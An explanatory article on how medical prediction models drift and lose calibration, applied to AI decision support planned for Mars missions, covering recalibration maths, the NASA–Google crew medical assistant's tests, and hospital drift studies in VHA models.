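# Drift and miscalibration in adaptive medical AI on long space missions: detection, recalibration and external audit

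## What do drift and miscalibration mean for a medical AI far from Earth?

Here, a medical AI is a program that takes a patient's readings and returns an estimate, usually the probability that the patient has or will soon develop some condition. Such software is already common on Earth. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how these systems degrade, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had listed 1,016 AI-enabled medical devices by March 2025. Mission planners want comparable tools for a voyage to Mars, during which the crew will have to look after its own sick.

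Drift is a change over time in the data, in the relationship between the data and the outcome, or in the model. It can make the model's output less reliable. Miscalibration is a systematic gap between the risks a model predicts and how often the events occur. Drift often causes miscalibration, but a model can also be miscalibrated when the mission launches.

Suppose that a crew member several months out from Earth has a fever and a fast pulse. The onboard model puts her risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at 10%. The ship carries two courses of the intravenous antibiotic she would need, and no one can send more. Before launch, the flight surgeons decided that the crew should start the drug at a risk of 8% or more. If untreated sepsis means a loss L, and using up one course means a loss C, then treatment is worthwhile when the risk p times L exceeds C, or p > C/L (assuming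 the drug works). The surgeons judged C to be 8% of L. At 10%, the crew gives her the drug. But if only 6% of patients with such readings have sepsis, the model overstated her risk and the crew should have saved the course.

### Calibration and discrimination

In this case the crew needs calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among cases to which a well-calibrated model gives a 10% risk, about 10% have the event.

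Discrimination is how well a model ranks people who have the event above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event was given a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A model can lose its calibration while keeping its discrimination. If five patients have true risks of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, a model that doubles each figure predicts 4%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The patients are still ranked in the same order, so the AUC is unchanged, but every predicted risk is twice the true one. Guan and colleagues cite a real example, a nine-year study of kidney-injury models whose ranking held up while their predicted risks drifted away from patients' actual outcomes.

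A hospital can sometimes tolerate a model that ranks patients correctly but gives inaccurate risk estimates. A ward with three monitored beds and twenty patients mostly needs to know who is sickest, and a good ranking is enough for that. On a ship with one feverish crew member, there is nobody to rank her against. The crew will compare her risk estimate with a threshold, so an error in the estimate directly affects their decision. Because AUC measures ranking, a high AUC from a hospital trial is less reassuring for a Mars crew than it might seem.

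### Recalibration with two numbers

Statisticians describe the gap between predicted and real risk with a short equation:

logit P(Y=1) = a + b · logit(p)

Here p is the model's predicted risk, Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1−p)). To find a and b, an analyst fits a logistic regression to past cases with known outcomes, using logit(p) as the only input. Ideally, a = 0 and b = 1, and the equation returns p unchanged.

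The intercept a moves all the risks up or down together, and the slope b stretches or squeezes them. A slope below 1 means that the model's predictions are too extreme, with low risks too low and high risks too high, while a slope above 1 means that they are not extreme enough. As long as b is positive, neither correction changes the order of the patients, so recalibration does not change the AUC. The table gives the real frequency corresponding to a model's prediction for three pairs of values.

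| Model's risk | a = −0.55, b = 1 | a = 0, b = 0.5 | a = 0, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2% | 12.5% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 6% | 25% | 3.6% |
| 30% | 20% | 40% | 22% |
| 60% | 46% | 55% | 65% |
| 90% | 84% | 75% | 96% |

A cruder check is the O/E ratio, the number of observed events divided by the expected number, which is the sum of the model's predicted risks. A ratio of 1 means that the average predicted risk equals the observed event rate.

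Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% risk, and 60 of them have the event. The expected count is 100, so O/E is 0.6. Chance is a poor explanation for the shortfall. If the true risk were 10% and the patients were independent, the count would have a standard deviation of about 9.5, so 60 is more than four standard deviations below 100. The logit of 0.10 is −2.20 and the logit of 0.06 is −2.75, so with b held at 1, the intercept must fall by about 0.55. The analyst has to hold b fixed here because patients who all have the same predicted risk provide no information about the slope. The corrected risk is 6%, which is below the crew's 8% threshold, so the crew saves its antibiotic.

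Multiplying each risk by 0.6 would have given the same answer in this example, but in other cases multiplication can push a risk above 100%. With an O/E of 1.5, a predicted risk of 70% would become 105%. Adjusting the logits instead keeps every risk between 0 and 100%.

The O/E ratio can also be 1 when the model is badly miscalibrated. Suppose a model gives 500 patients a 2% risk and another 500 an 18% risk, so it predicts 10 events in the low-risk group and 90 in the high-risk group. If 30 and 70 occur instead, the total is still 100 and O/E is 1, but the low-risk group's real risk is three times what the model predicted. The fitted values reveal the problem, because they are about a = −1.22 and b = 0.39, whereas a well-calibrated model would have a = 0 and b = 1. These checks need many patients. Four crew members at 10% risk each have 0.4 expected events between them, so O/E is 0 if no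 events occur and 2.5 if one does, and it cannot come close to 0.6.

### What can shift

Guan and colleagues sort the changes that degrade a model by which part of the joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y has shifted.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while the link between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, a model trained on elderly patients might be used in a younger group to which the same diagnostic logic applies. If the model also captured the link correctly for younger people, its risk estimates remain accurate for them. But if the training data included few younger patients, its estimates for them are extrapolations that nobody has checked.

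Prevalence shift, which the review calls label shift, means that the outcome becomes more or less common while the patients who have it look the same as before, so P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. An outbreak causes this, and so does moving a model between hospitals. In the review's example, a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis underestimates the risk at a hospital where 20% do. If nothing else differs, Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. A patient's odds of disease are the prior odds times a factor for how well the readings fit the disease. That factor stays fixed while the prior odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, so every patient's odds must rise by the same factor of 2.25. Someone at 10% should be at 20%, and someone at 30% should be at 49%. In the recalibration equation this is a = 0.81 with b = 1. Because a pure prevalence shift changes only the intercept, it is the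 easiest kind of drift to repair once someone knows the new prevalence.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), which means that the same reading comes to mean something different. Guan and colleagues give the example of a revised clinical guideline that leads doctors to label the same readings differently. Treatment can also cause concept drift. A beta blocker slows the heart, so a normal pulse in a patient who takes one is weaker evidence against internal bleeding than it was before the prescription. Adjusting a and b may help on average, but it treats all patients with the same predicted risk alike. The model itself has to change to distinguish patients on the drug from those who are not.

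Real cases seldom involve only one kind of change. In the kidney-injury study, both the event rate and the relationship between predictors and outcome had changed. On a Mars mission, the model would first be used on a crew instead of the hospital population, and conditions would then keep changing for two or three years. Any error caused by the initial switch is miscalibration present from the start, so a monitor that compares month six with month one would not find it.

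Drift is also different from a single bad input. A loose electrode or an absurd laboratory value can produce one confident, wrong answer without any change in the population. The review calls such anomalies "hard failures" and a slow decline a "soft failure". A crew needs protection from both, and checking each incoming reading may catch a loose electrode but will do little about a doubling in a condition's prevalence.

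### Locked and adaptive models

Everything described so far could happen to a locked model, whose parameters stay fixed between approved updates. Such a model returns the same risk for the same readings in month twenty as in month two, even though the world around it has changed. Guan and colleagues describe one form of this as knowledge staleness, for instance when a model keeps applying outdated diagnostic criteria. An engineer who reruns a locked model on a reference case set, a fixed collection of cases with known answers, will get identical results every time. The engineer can use the rerun to confirm that the software is intact, but not to check whether the cases still resemble the patient.

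An adaptive model changes its parameters, thresholds or stored baselines from data it receives during operation, so the same readings can produce a different risk estimate in month twenty than in month two. These changes are meant to improve the model, but they can also make it worse. This can happen even in a simple alarm that sounds when a crew member's resting pulse rises 20 beats per minute above his own average over the past month. If he falls ill slowly, the average rises with his pulse and the alarm stays silent, even though its rule has not changed since launch. More complex models can also suffer catastrophic forgetting, in which an update on new data makes the model lose some of what it learned from older data.

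The two kinds of change can be hard to tell apart from outside, particularly when a supplier revises the software. The review reports a study that gave GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, the same radiology examination questions twice, several months apart. The model chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Because the questions were the same, a change in the world does not explain the different answers. But language models can also vary from one run to the next, so the figure does not measure drift alone.

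On a Mars mission, medical AI could either receive updates prepared by people on Earth or learn on board. *Medical System Concept of Operations for Mars Exploration Mission-11* (Urbina, 2019), a NASA planning document, lists as a goal using knowledge gained during the flight and on the ground to update the medical system's decision support and its models for predicting crew health. It does not specify which method would be used.

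### Far from help

No crew has made the trip, so its known limits come from planning assumptions and orbital calculations. Urbina assumes a mission of two to three years with at most four people, at least one of them trained as a physician. That person would be the crew medical officer, responsible for medical care on board. A second crew member would assist, though NASA had yet to determine the level of skill required. Flight surgeons on Earth would advise but no longer direct care, and onboard references and decision support would partly make up for this. In the worst case, the physician becomes the patient and the assistant has to rely on the software.

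The roles change because of the signal delay. At the greatest distance, a radio message takes about 22 minutes to arrive, so a question and its answer take at least 44. The crew can wait that long for advice on a rash or a toothache, but in an acute emergency they will have to act before the answer arrives. In *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculated the delay for four possible trajectories and found that it peaks between 400 and 500 days into the flight.

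Earth may be unable to answer for a few weeks. About every 26 months the Sun lies between Earth and Mars, and charged particles near it distort radio signals even before its disc blocks the path. The length of the interruption depends on the radio band and on how close to the Sun a signal can pass and still be usable. Assuming that the link fails within 2 degrees of the Sun, McBrayer and colleagues found about 13 days of disruption for missions with a long stay at Mars, and 20 or 21 days for short-stay missions, which meet it about two months into the journey home. Every trajectory they examined had one such period. A relay spacecraft well away from the line between the planets could carry messages around the Sun, adding about five minutes each way, so whether a crew faces a blackout depends partly on money. Unlike illness, the blackout can be predicted years ahead.

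The data rate is less certain. Urbina expects bandwidth to restrict what the crew can send but gives no figure. The Space Review's *AI and Army astronauts* (2026), an opinion article, puts the rate at about 3.1 megabits per second for Mars, compared with 600 for the International Space Station, and argues that sending continuous body measurements to Earth would be practically impossible. The Mars figure does not quite support that claim, because a gigabyte would take about 43 minutes to send, and the link could carry a few gigabytes a day if only the medical system used it. Since everything else on the ship needs the same link, doctors on Earth will probably receive only a selection of the data, and receive it late.

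Urbina lists no evacuation capability for the transit to Mars, the time in orbit or the return. In a white paper on mission aborts, NASA (2023) found that a crew that turned back on day 30 of an example 850-day flight would reach Earth nearly a year after setting out. The analysis covers one trajectory and assumes no spare propellant for an abort, so other designs might do somewhat better, but according to the paper, an abort would take months whatever the engine. The lack of resupply is a little less certain, because planners could station cargo along the route or send it after the crew, and Urbina does not exclude either. However, *A qualitative investigation of space exploration medical evacuation risks*, a peer-reviewed study from 2023, expects "minimal to nonexistent resupply" beyond low Earth orbit. A crew member deciding whether to use the last course of an antibiotic would be wise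 to assume that it cannot be replaced.

The early return of Crew-11, a four-person crew on the International Space Station, shows how much medical help a crew far from Earth would lose. On 7 January 2026 the NASA astronaut Mike Fincke was eating dinner when he suddenly could not speak. The episode lasted roughly 20 minutes, he told the Associated Press in an interview that the Los Angeles Times published as *He suddenly couldn't speak in space* (2026). His six crewmates gathered round within seconds, called flight surgeons on the ground and used the station's ultrasound machine. No doctor was on board, according to Mint's *This NASA astronaut suddenly couldn't speak in space*, which cites CNN, although NASA's administrator did not think one would have changed the outcome.

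NASA announced the next day that the crew would come home early (Dinner, 2026, *NASA reveals the astronaut who required 1st medical evacuation*). Fincke called the return "not an emergency" and said its purpose was advanced medical imaging that the station lacked (NASA, 2026). The capsule splashed down off San Diego on 15 January, about a month ahead of schedule, and NASA had a hospital ready for all four crew members (NASA, 2026). It was the station's first medical evacuation, though the Soviet programme had earlier carried out three from space.

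The crew splashed down eight days after the first symptom, and NASA could have brought them back faster if necessary. If the same episode had happened near Mars at its greatest distance from Earth, it would have ended at about the time the first call for help reached Earth. The reply would have arrived some 22 minutes later, and the crew could not have reached a scanner in time.

By late March, doctors on Earth had ruled out a heart attack but still could not say what had happened. This matters for calibration because an event can be counted as observed in an O/E ratio only if someone knows that it occurred. If a model on the station had given Fincke a 10% risk of a particular condition that evening, his doctors might still not have known whether to record the outcome as a 1 or a 0, even after weeks of tests in well-equipped hospitals.

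## Which medical AI systems are planned for long missions, and would they learn in flight?

To learn from its crew, a model would need to compare its predictions with what was actually wrong with each patient, which Fincke's doctors could not determine in his case. Few of the systems proposed for long missions would clearly learn this way. MEDEA, a concept design published in 2020 without a working version, has the most detailed plan for retraining a model on crew data. The assistant that NASA and Google have tested on simulated patients appears to use a locked model, although other parts of the assistant can change.

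### Retraining on crew data

MEDEA would advise a crew bound for Mars during medical emergencies, including when the crew medical officer is the patient. Its designer started from ten principles. The software should give advice in real time, tailor it to the patient, draw on data from life support and health monitors, and work without help from Earth. It should continuously adapt its predictions as bodies and conditions change. It should follow NASA's order of priorities, which ranks the vehicle's survival first, then the crew's health and safety, then the success of the mission and its payload. It should budget the drugs and equipment on board and meet Level of Care V, NASA's medical standard for missions that cannot bring a seriously ill patient home. The last two principles are ethical, with one covering duties to astronauts, such as informing them of risks and keeping their health data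 private, and the other requiring the AI to be fair, explainable and traceable.

The system has four modules. A decision module on the ship uses the patient's symptoms, signals and notes to make five predictions: whether the condition threatens life, how long treatment can wait, whether it creates an ethical dilemma for the mission, how long treatment will last, and which diagnoses fit best. It then chooses a type of care and plans the treatment around the available supplies. An interoperability module translates data between the ship's medical systems. A support module handles legal and ethical requirements and verifies performance, and a learning module updates the models.

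Calibration matters from the first prediction because the crew acts at once if the software classifies a condition as life-threatening and too urgent to wait for a reply from Earth. Overestimating the risk could make the crew skip a consultation it had time for, and underestimating it could make the crew wait too long.

MEDEA's designer expected a model trained on Earth to become obsolete soon after launch. Arrhythmia, kidney stones and skin inflammation are more common in space, which is a prevalence shift. Diseases may also look different in bodies altered by weightlessness and radiation. The designer called this concept drift, but defined it as a change in P(X|Y), the readings a given disease produces, whereas Guan and colleagues define it as a change in P(Y|X), the probability of disease given the readings. A change in one usually changes the other. Suppose a symptom occurs in 60% of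 people with a disease and 15% of people without it. If 10% of people have the disease, someone with the symptom has odds of 1/9 × 60/15 = 4/9 of having it, or a risk of 31%. If weightlessness then raises the 15% to 30% while the disease stays equally common, the odds fall to 2/9 and the risk to 18%, but a locked model would still give 31%.

Although one principle is independence from Earth, the learning module would be on Earth. The ship would have to send crew data there and receive the updated model back. Between updates, including during a communications blackout of two or three weeks, the ship would carry a locked model. This arrangement is slow, but it would let specialists test an update before the crew used it.

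The designer considered three ways to keep the model current: retraining it on all the historical data, periodically adjusting its parameters with new cases, or choosing a robust model that tolerates changing conditions. The designer chose periodic adjustment, known as continual learning, partly because there is no registry of medical data from exploration missions. This method does not need constant access to old data, but it risks catastrophic forgetting.

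The plan is much vaguer about how updates would work in practice. New cases would be added periodically, but the plan doesn't specify a time interval, number of cases or drop in performance that would trigger an update. The designer suggested monitoring the data with a statistical method that tracks trends, seasonal patterns and abrupt changes in their distribution. This could show that the crew's readings had changed, but not that the new model gave better advice. The support module would verify performance continuously, on the ship and on Earth. However, the design doesn't set a level of accuracy or calibration that an updated model must reach, or include a procedure for returning to the previous version if the new one is worse.

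The 2020 design has a similar gap in traceability. An investigator should be able to examine responsibility for any medical decision at any time and confirm that the knowledge behind it was current. For an adaptive model, this would mean keeping every version that had advised the crew, along with the data that produced it, and the design does not require that.

A crew would also give the model few cases to learn from. Medical records from the International Space Station show about 1.12 cases of rash or hypersensitivity per year of flight and 0.97 cases of upper respiratory symptoms. If those rates apply to each person and hold on a Mars mission, four people away for two and a half years would have about 11 cases of rash or hypersensitivity and 10 of upper respiratory symptoms. Planners have listed 135 conditions for which a Mars crew should prepare, but most would probably never occur on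 a single mission, so the model would have no new cases from which to relearn them.

MEDEA's designer acknowledged in the 2020 proposal that continual learning was still an unsolved problem on Earth, and that its success in space was the design's main hypothesis. The proposal includes no experiment testing this hypothesis. A table in it compares the expected benefits of MEDEA with those of human doctors and software made for Earth, listing adaptation to altered bodies as an advantage of MEDEA and being static as a weakness of the Earth software. The comparison is reasonable as a statement of aims, but it leaves out the possibility that an update could make the model worse.

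### Personal baselines

*Beyond Low Earth Orbit* (Scott, Antonsen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a broader system, called Precision Space Health, that would "adapt and respond to newly accumulated data". The team, from NASA centres, contractors and universities, drew its recommendations from a NASA workshop on artificial intelligence and space biology.

The software would combine a crew member's medical records with laboratory markers, molecular data, and data on behaviour and the body's microbes. It would start collecting these data while the person was healthy, so it could look for departures from their own baseline. For an astronaut whose resting pulse is usually 48, a resting pulse of 75 may be an early sign of illness, even though a doctor would consider it normal in a new patient.

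In such a system, "adapt" could mean that engineers retrain the predictive model, that the software revises each person's baseline, or that a locked model calculates a new risk from the latest readings. Only the first two would make the system adaptive in the sense used here. A baseline recorded before launch may make normal adjustment to weightlessness look like disease, but one that the software keeps revising has the same weakness as the pulse alarm described earlier.

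Scott and colleagues want the system to be as autonomous as possible but keep the crew responsible for evaluating and acting on its results. The system would explain its findings to the crew medical officer. A doctor can use such an explanation to question one recommendation, but detecting whether an update has damaged the model requires results from many patients.

In 2021 the tools ready for spaceflight only monitored health. Crews in low Earth orbit had occasional assessments and weekly private video conferences with doctors on the ground, with little or no analysis on board. The paper cites NASA's Twins Study, which compared an astronaut with his identical twin, as proof that researchers can collect many kinds of health data from one person over time. The study supports the paper's proposed data collection, but it is not evidence that a model could learn safely from the data.

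### The assistant that NASA and Google have tested

The Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant has gone further than either of these proposals. *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space* (Kelly, 2025) describes it as a proof of concept trained on spaceflight literature. Kelly is a Google vice president, so this is the developer's own account. The assistant questions the user about a patient and recommends a diagnosis and treatment, using a large language model, a program that generates text in response to text.

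The underlying model has changed during development. *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation (OSCE) of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Clinical Decision Support System* (Nelson, Al and colleagues, 2025) lists Llama 3.1 for the 2025 test. Llama 3.1 is an open model from Meta that comes in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. *Doc-in-a-Box* (Garcia, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025), presented at the same conference, describes a switch from OpenBio, a medical model with 70 billion parameters, to a Mistral model with 24 billion. The team switched because they needed a model that could run on local hardware. Their design uses several agents, each a language model with its own role, such as nurse, laboratory technician or manager.

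The NASA team worked with Google to train an open-source model on Google's Vertex AI cloud platform, using space medicine resources, according to *Intelligent Systems to Support Crew Health and Performance During Earth-Independent Medical Operations* by Ejenta, a health-monitoring company that connected its own software to the assistant. A Mars crew could not depend on an Earth-based cloud, so the developers have since moved the assistant to a machine that needs no outside connection. By 2026, Red Hat, which supports the open-source software that runs the models, had reported tests on the ground-based twin of the International Space Station's Spaceborne Computer. This version handles images as well as text. Red Hat's account gives no new accuracy figures.

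The team has also added an ultrasound probe. In a demonstration at Johnson Space Center, the assistant guided someone playing the crew medical officer through a simulated case of flank pain, including a scan for a kidney stone. Le (2026), in *NASA Human Research Program's Continue Using of AI Technology to Mitigate Exploration Medical Risk*, describes the ultrasound work as a successful demonstration of real-time diagnosis during a simulated mission. Because the patient was also simulated, the demonstration shows that the equipment and software worked together, but not how often the diagnosis would be right in orbit.

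It has not been decided whether the assistant will fly. Red Hat writes of a "final push" to the space station, but also expects a demonstration to NASA's leadership, who would then evaluate further use. Ejenta is more cautious, saying that the prototype uses no personal health information and supports no operational decisions, and that NASA is not developing in-flight software.

### What the 2025 scores measure

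News reports gave the assistant's results as 88% for an ankle injury, 80% for ear pain and 74% for flank pain. The Jerusalem Post called these figures "physician-rated diagnostic accuracy", which makes it sound as though the assistant had correctly diagnosed 88 out of 100 ankle injuries.

There was one case of each kind. Nelson and colleagues used an objective structured clinical examination, a test in which medical students work through a simulated patient case while examiners mark them. In this study, a human volunteer played the crew medical officer and consulted the assistant, which moved from the patient's history and physical examination to possible diagnoses and a plan of care. Three physicians marked the result, so the percentages are examination scores. A system could score 88% with the correct diagnosis and some mistakes in treatment, or with a good examination and the wrong diagnosis.

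In the abstract by Nelson and colleagues, the assistant scored higher for diagnosis than for treatment, and it sometimes had trouble with complex cases that required more context. The lower treatment score matters on a ship with no resupply, because a crew could identify an infection correctly and still waste its last suitable antibiotic.

Three cases are too few to estimate how often the assistant fails. Even if it had diagnosed all three correctly, the usual 95% confidence limit would allow a failure rate of up to 63%, since a system that fails that often would still get three out of three right about one time in 20. Three cases also could not establish calibration, and the abstract did not list it among the main criteria. Kelly wrote that the initial trials covered a "wide range of medical scenarios". Either Google counted trials that Nelson and colleagues did not present, or Kelly overstated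 the range.

The two conference presentations also give slightly different results. Garcia and colleagues give a range of 77–88% "accuracy vs. physician", while the lowest score Nelson and colleagues report is 74%. It is unclear whether both teams were describing the same run or even the same model.

Nelson and colleagues report strong agreement between the raters, with correlations of 0.74, 0.76 and 0.9996. But correlation measures only whether two raters' marks rise and fall together, so their scores would correlate perfectly even if one rater marked every case ten points lower than the other. The researchers also do not specify in the presentation which marks they used in the calculation. If they compared only the three case totals, two raters whose marks were unrelated could reach a correlation of at least 0.74 nearly a quarter of the time.

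The three raters may not have been independent of the project. They were an anaesthesiologist and pain specialist, an obstetrician-gynaecologist, and an internist and astronaut. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Medical Diagnosis and Treatment During Space Exploration Missions*, by Lacinski, Steller and colleagues, lists two of the test's authors, Nelson and Steller, in departments of anaesthesiology and of obstetrics and gynaecology. The matching specialties do not prove that they rated their own system, but an external audit would need to rule that out.

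### What can change in a locked assistant

The assistant's language model is most likely locked, meaning that its weights (its internal parameters) change only when someone installs a new version. In the published accounts cited here, NASA, Google, Ejenta and Red Hat don't explicitly state that the weights stay fixed in use, but they don't describe training the model on crew data during a mission either. Red Hat describes "local AI inference", which means generating answers with an already trained model. It packages the models in containers, which are bundles of software that run the same way on different machines.

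Its advice could still change. We can write an answer as

answer = f(θ, instructions, documents, patient history, current readings)

where θ stands for the weights. Keeping θ fixed leaves the other four inputs free to vary, on top of the random variation between one run and the next.

A software update could replace θ altogether, as the switch to the Mistral model did. The new model would need its own examination, because the old model's scores would not apply to it. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 24 billion parameters occupies 48 gigabytes. Sending it to a ship near Mars would take about 34 hours at the 3.1 megabits per second that The Space Review gives for Mars, provided that the rate applies in that direction and nothing else uses the link. Engineers could shorten the transfer by compressing the model or sending only the parts that had changed.

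New instructions would be far easier to send, since they might fill a few kilobytes and arrive almost as soon as the radio signal did. They could also matter a great deal. Nelson and colleagues listed "Prompt is EVERYthing" among their lessons, and the prompt is the text that tells the model what to do. A seemingly minor edit could therefore deserve as much testing as a new model.

The documents available to the assistant can also change. Le describes an agreement between NASA and UpToDate, a medical reference service, to use UpToDate's guidelines and recommendations in the decision-support system. If the assistant looks up this material when it answers, a revised guideline could change its treatment advice without changing the model's weights. This would help with outdated knowledge, but the model could also misread a new document it had not been tested on.

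Patient history is the hardest input to classify. The prototype contains no personal health information, but a flight version would be of limited use without a record of a patient's recent infections and current medications. Reading that record does not make a model adaptive. But if the software also uses the record to calculate a new normal pulse for the patient and judges later readings against it, the system is adaptive even though its language model is locked.

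Ejenta's part of the system could add this kind of adaptation. Its platform connects medical devices and environmental sensors to "intelligent agents" that would run on the spacecraft. In a general description of its business, the company says its agents learn from connected devices and health records, but it does not specify whether the agents in NASA's prototype do so. Anyone testing the assistant with a reference case set would need to include these agents and their stored data, because the language model alone could pass while the complete system gave different advice.

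### Other models and a robot

The assistant is one of several language-model projects at NASA. Le, Blackwelder and colleagues (2025), in *NASA Human Research Program's Use of AI Technology to Mitigate Exploration Medical Risk*, report work with Google and Microsoft on "space medicine-literate" models. They also plan to link commercial tools and databases through a wider system of agents. In their short account of early development, they do not say whether any of these models would learn on board.

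Lacinski and colleagues looked for existing tools that could help a crew medical officer with conditions likely to arise on a lunar mission of about nine months. They included 455 studies, published between 2017 and 2023. Among them was Mandy, a 2017 chatbot for interviewing patients on Earth, whose developers proposed that it learn incrementally from new cases. For space, Lacinski and colleagues favour "supervised AI" that physicians curate. This would presumably give doctors some control over what the software learns, although curating its medical knowledge is a separate task from approving each change to its parameters.

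The newest addition is a robot, which *NASA, Google test AI-powered medical robot for deep space missions* (Dille, 2026) described in late October 2026 as a proof of concept. It builds on the digital assistant and could fetch and position an ultrasound machine while the crew medical officer interprets the scan, according to TechRadar's *Google is building NASA a robot doctor for use on future deep space missions*. In early laboratory trials, it successfully located and moved a medical bag 85% of the time. That figure measures fetching rather than medical skill, so it is not comparable with the assistant's examination scores.

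The robot's developers train its models in Google's cloud and rehearse its movements in simulation before it handles real equipment, according to 24tv.ua's *NASA привлекает Google к разработке нового робота, который будет помогать астронавтам на Марсе*, which cites Google's blog. They have also tested about 15 compact computers to find one that could run the robot locally. The reported plans cover running the models locally but not training them there.

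The table compares the systems by what would change during a mission. "Unspecified" means that the answer is unclear from the published descriptions discussed above.

| System | What adapts | On which data | Who checks it | How far tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDEA | Model parameters, updated on Earth | Crew cases, with data from Earth and the space station | Its own support module; no outside reviewer specified | Concept design only |
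| Precision Space Health | Unspecified; possibly models, personal baselines or both | Medical, molecular, behavioural and microbiome data from each crew member | Crew evaluate the results; checks on updates unspecified | Proposal; separate monitoring tools exist |
| Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant | Probably no weights in use; people can replace the model, instructions and documents | Space medicine material before use; no personal health data in the prototype | Physicians rated the 2025 test; checks in flight unspecified | Three simulated cases, an ultrasound demonstration and offline tests on the ground |
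| Ejenta's agents, connected to the assistant | Unspecified; possibly stored baselines | Device and sensor data; health records in the company's general product | Unspecified | Ultrasound demonstration with a simulated patient |
| NASA and Google's robot | No learning in flight described | Cloud training and simulation before use | Crew medical officer supervises its medical tasks | Early laboratory trials, including moving a medical bag |

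## How much do clinical models drift in hospitals?

NASA's digital assistant has so far advised only on simulated patients, so the evidence on how fast medical models drift in use comes mostly from hospitals. In studies that followed locked models for years, the models usually kept ranking patients about as well as before, but their predicted risks became too high. This change was often slow, but in the largest study most of it happened within a year.

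### A national model before and during the pandemic

The US Veterans Health Administration (VHA) uses a logistic regression model called Care Assessment Needs (CAN) to score more than 5 million patients on their risk of being admitted to hospital or dying within 90 days. Developers trained the version discussed here on records from 2016, and the VHA began using it in January 2019. The software turns each predicted risk into a percentile rank from 0 to 99, and several VHA offices treat anyone ranked 90 or above as high-risk.

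Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the algorithm's scores for each December from 2016 to 2020 and checked veterans' outcomes by the following March. Their data cover 7.2 million people. They compared the scores of December 2016 with those of December 2018 to measure gradual drift, and those of December 2019 with those of December 2020 to measure sudden drift around the pandemic.

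One of the six measures was positive predictive value, the share of veterans flagged as high-risk who were admitted or died. None of the six changed significantly in the gradual period. In the sudden period, positive predictive value fell from 15.7% to 14.3%. Between 2016 and 2020, it fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the model wrongly flagged about 18,300 more veterans in the final year than it would have at the 2016 rate. Despite this decline, overall accuracy was 89.9% in both 2016 and 2020, because most veterans are at low risk and the model correctly leaves them unflagged.

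The sudden period accounts for only about a third of the total fall. Most of the rest came between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores, an interval that neither period covers. The table shows this using O/E ratios calculated from the published event rates and average predicted risks.

| Scores from December | Average predicted risk | Observed event rate | O/E ratio | High-risk veterans who had the event |
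|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.76% | 1.02 | 18.3% |
| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.88% | 1.02 | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.89% | 1.00 | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.13% | 0.80 | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 2.97% | 0.80 | 14.3% |

For three years, the average predicted risk was almost exactly right. A year later, the model predicted about 25% more events than occurred.

Kolla and colleagues attribute the drift mainly to the pandemic, but the timing makes this hard to accept for the 2019 scores. Even for a score calculated on 31 December 2019, the 90 days ended on 30 March 2020, and the US declared a national emergency only on 13 March. The weeks after the declaration made up about a fifth of the 90 days. The event rate also fell by about a fifth, so the pandemic could explain the whole fall only if almost nobody was admitted or died in those weeks. Other causes probably contributed. The researchers note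 that better data or new diagnostic criteria can change an event rate, but they do not identify such a cause here. The model's warnings may have prevented some admissions, but they are unlikely to explain a fall of a fifth among 5 million people.

Whatever its cause, the lower event rate explains nearly all of the fall in positive predictive value. The VHA always flags the top tenth of its patients, and in 2016 that tenth contained 48% of the veterans who went on to have the event. If it still contained 48% when the event rate was 2.97%, then 0.48 × 2.97%, or about 1.4% of all veterans, would be correctly flagged. That is about 14% of the flagged group, which is close to the actual positive predictive value. The model's ranking of patients had barely changed, and its AUC was stable too.

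The inputs also shifted, particularly those that recorded clinic visits, telephone consultations and laboratory tests. The researchers retrained the model without the inputs they suspected of causing the drift, but the drift was no smaller. The miscalibration was in the groups with the highest predicted risks, so lowering every risk by the same factor might not have fixed it.

The drift would have been easy to miss for a manager who watched only the VHA quality measure that tracks the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit. Between 2018 and 2020, that share fell from 2.9% to 2.6% and then rose to 2.8%. Over the same period, the share of those palliative care patients whom the model had wrongly flagged rose from 61% to 69%.

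### Slower drift over a decade

The nine-year study of kidney injury that Guan and colleagues cite also used VHA records. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models from 2003 admissions to predict which patients would develop acute kidney injury in hospital, then tested each model on the next nine years of admissions. The AUC stayed at roughly 0.75, but all seven models increasingly overpredicted the risk. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) report in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over those years, even though patients were older and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer.

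The regression models' overprediction grew over time, but it stayed small for the neural network and the random forest, which averages many decision trees. Davis and colleagues linked the growing overprediction to the falling rate of kidney injury, and the differences between methods to changes in how strongly each predictor was associated with the outcome. A regression can be right on average for the patients of 2003 while overestimating the risk for some kinds of patient and underestimating it for others. If patients whose risk it overestimates become more common, the errors stop cancelling out. A more flexible model may fit each kind of patient better, which would make it less sensitive to changes in the mix of patients.

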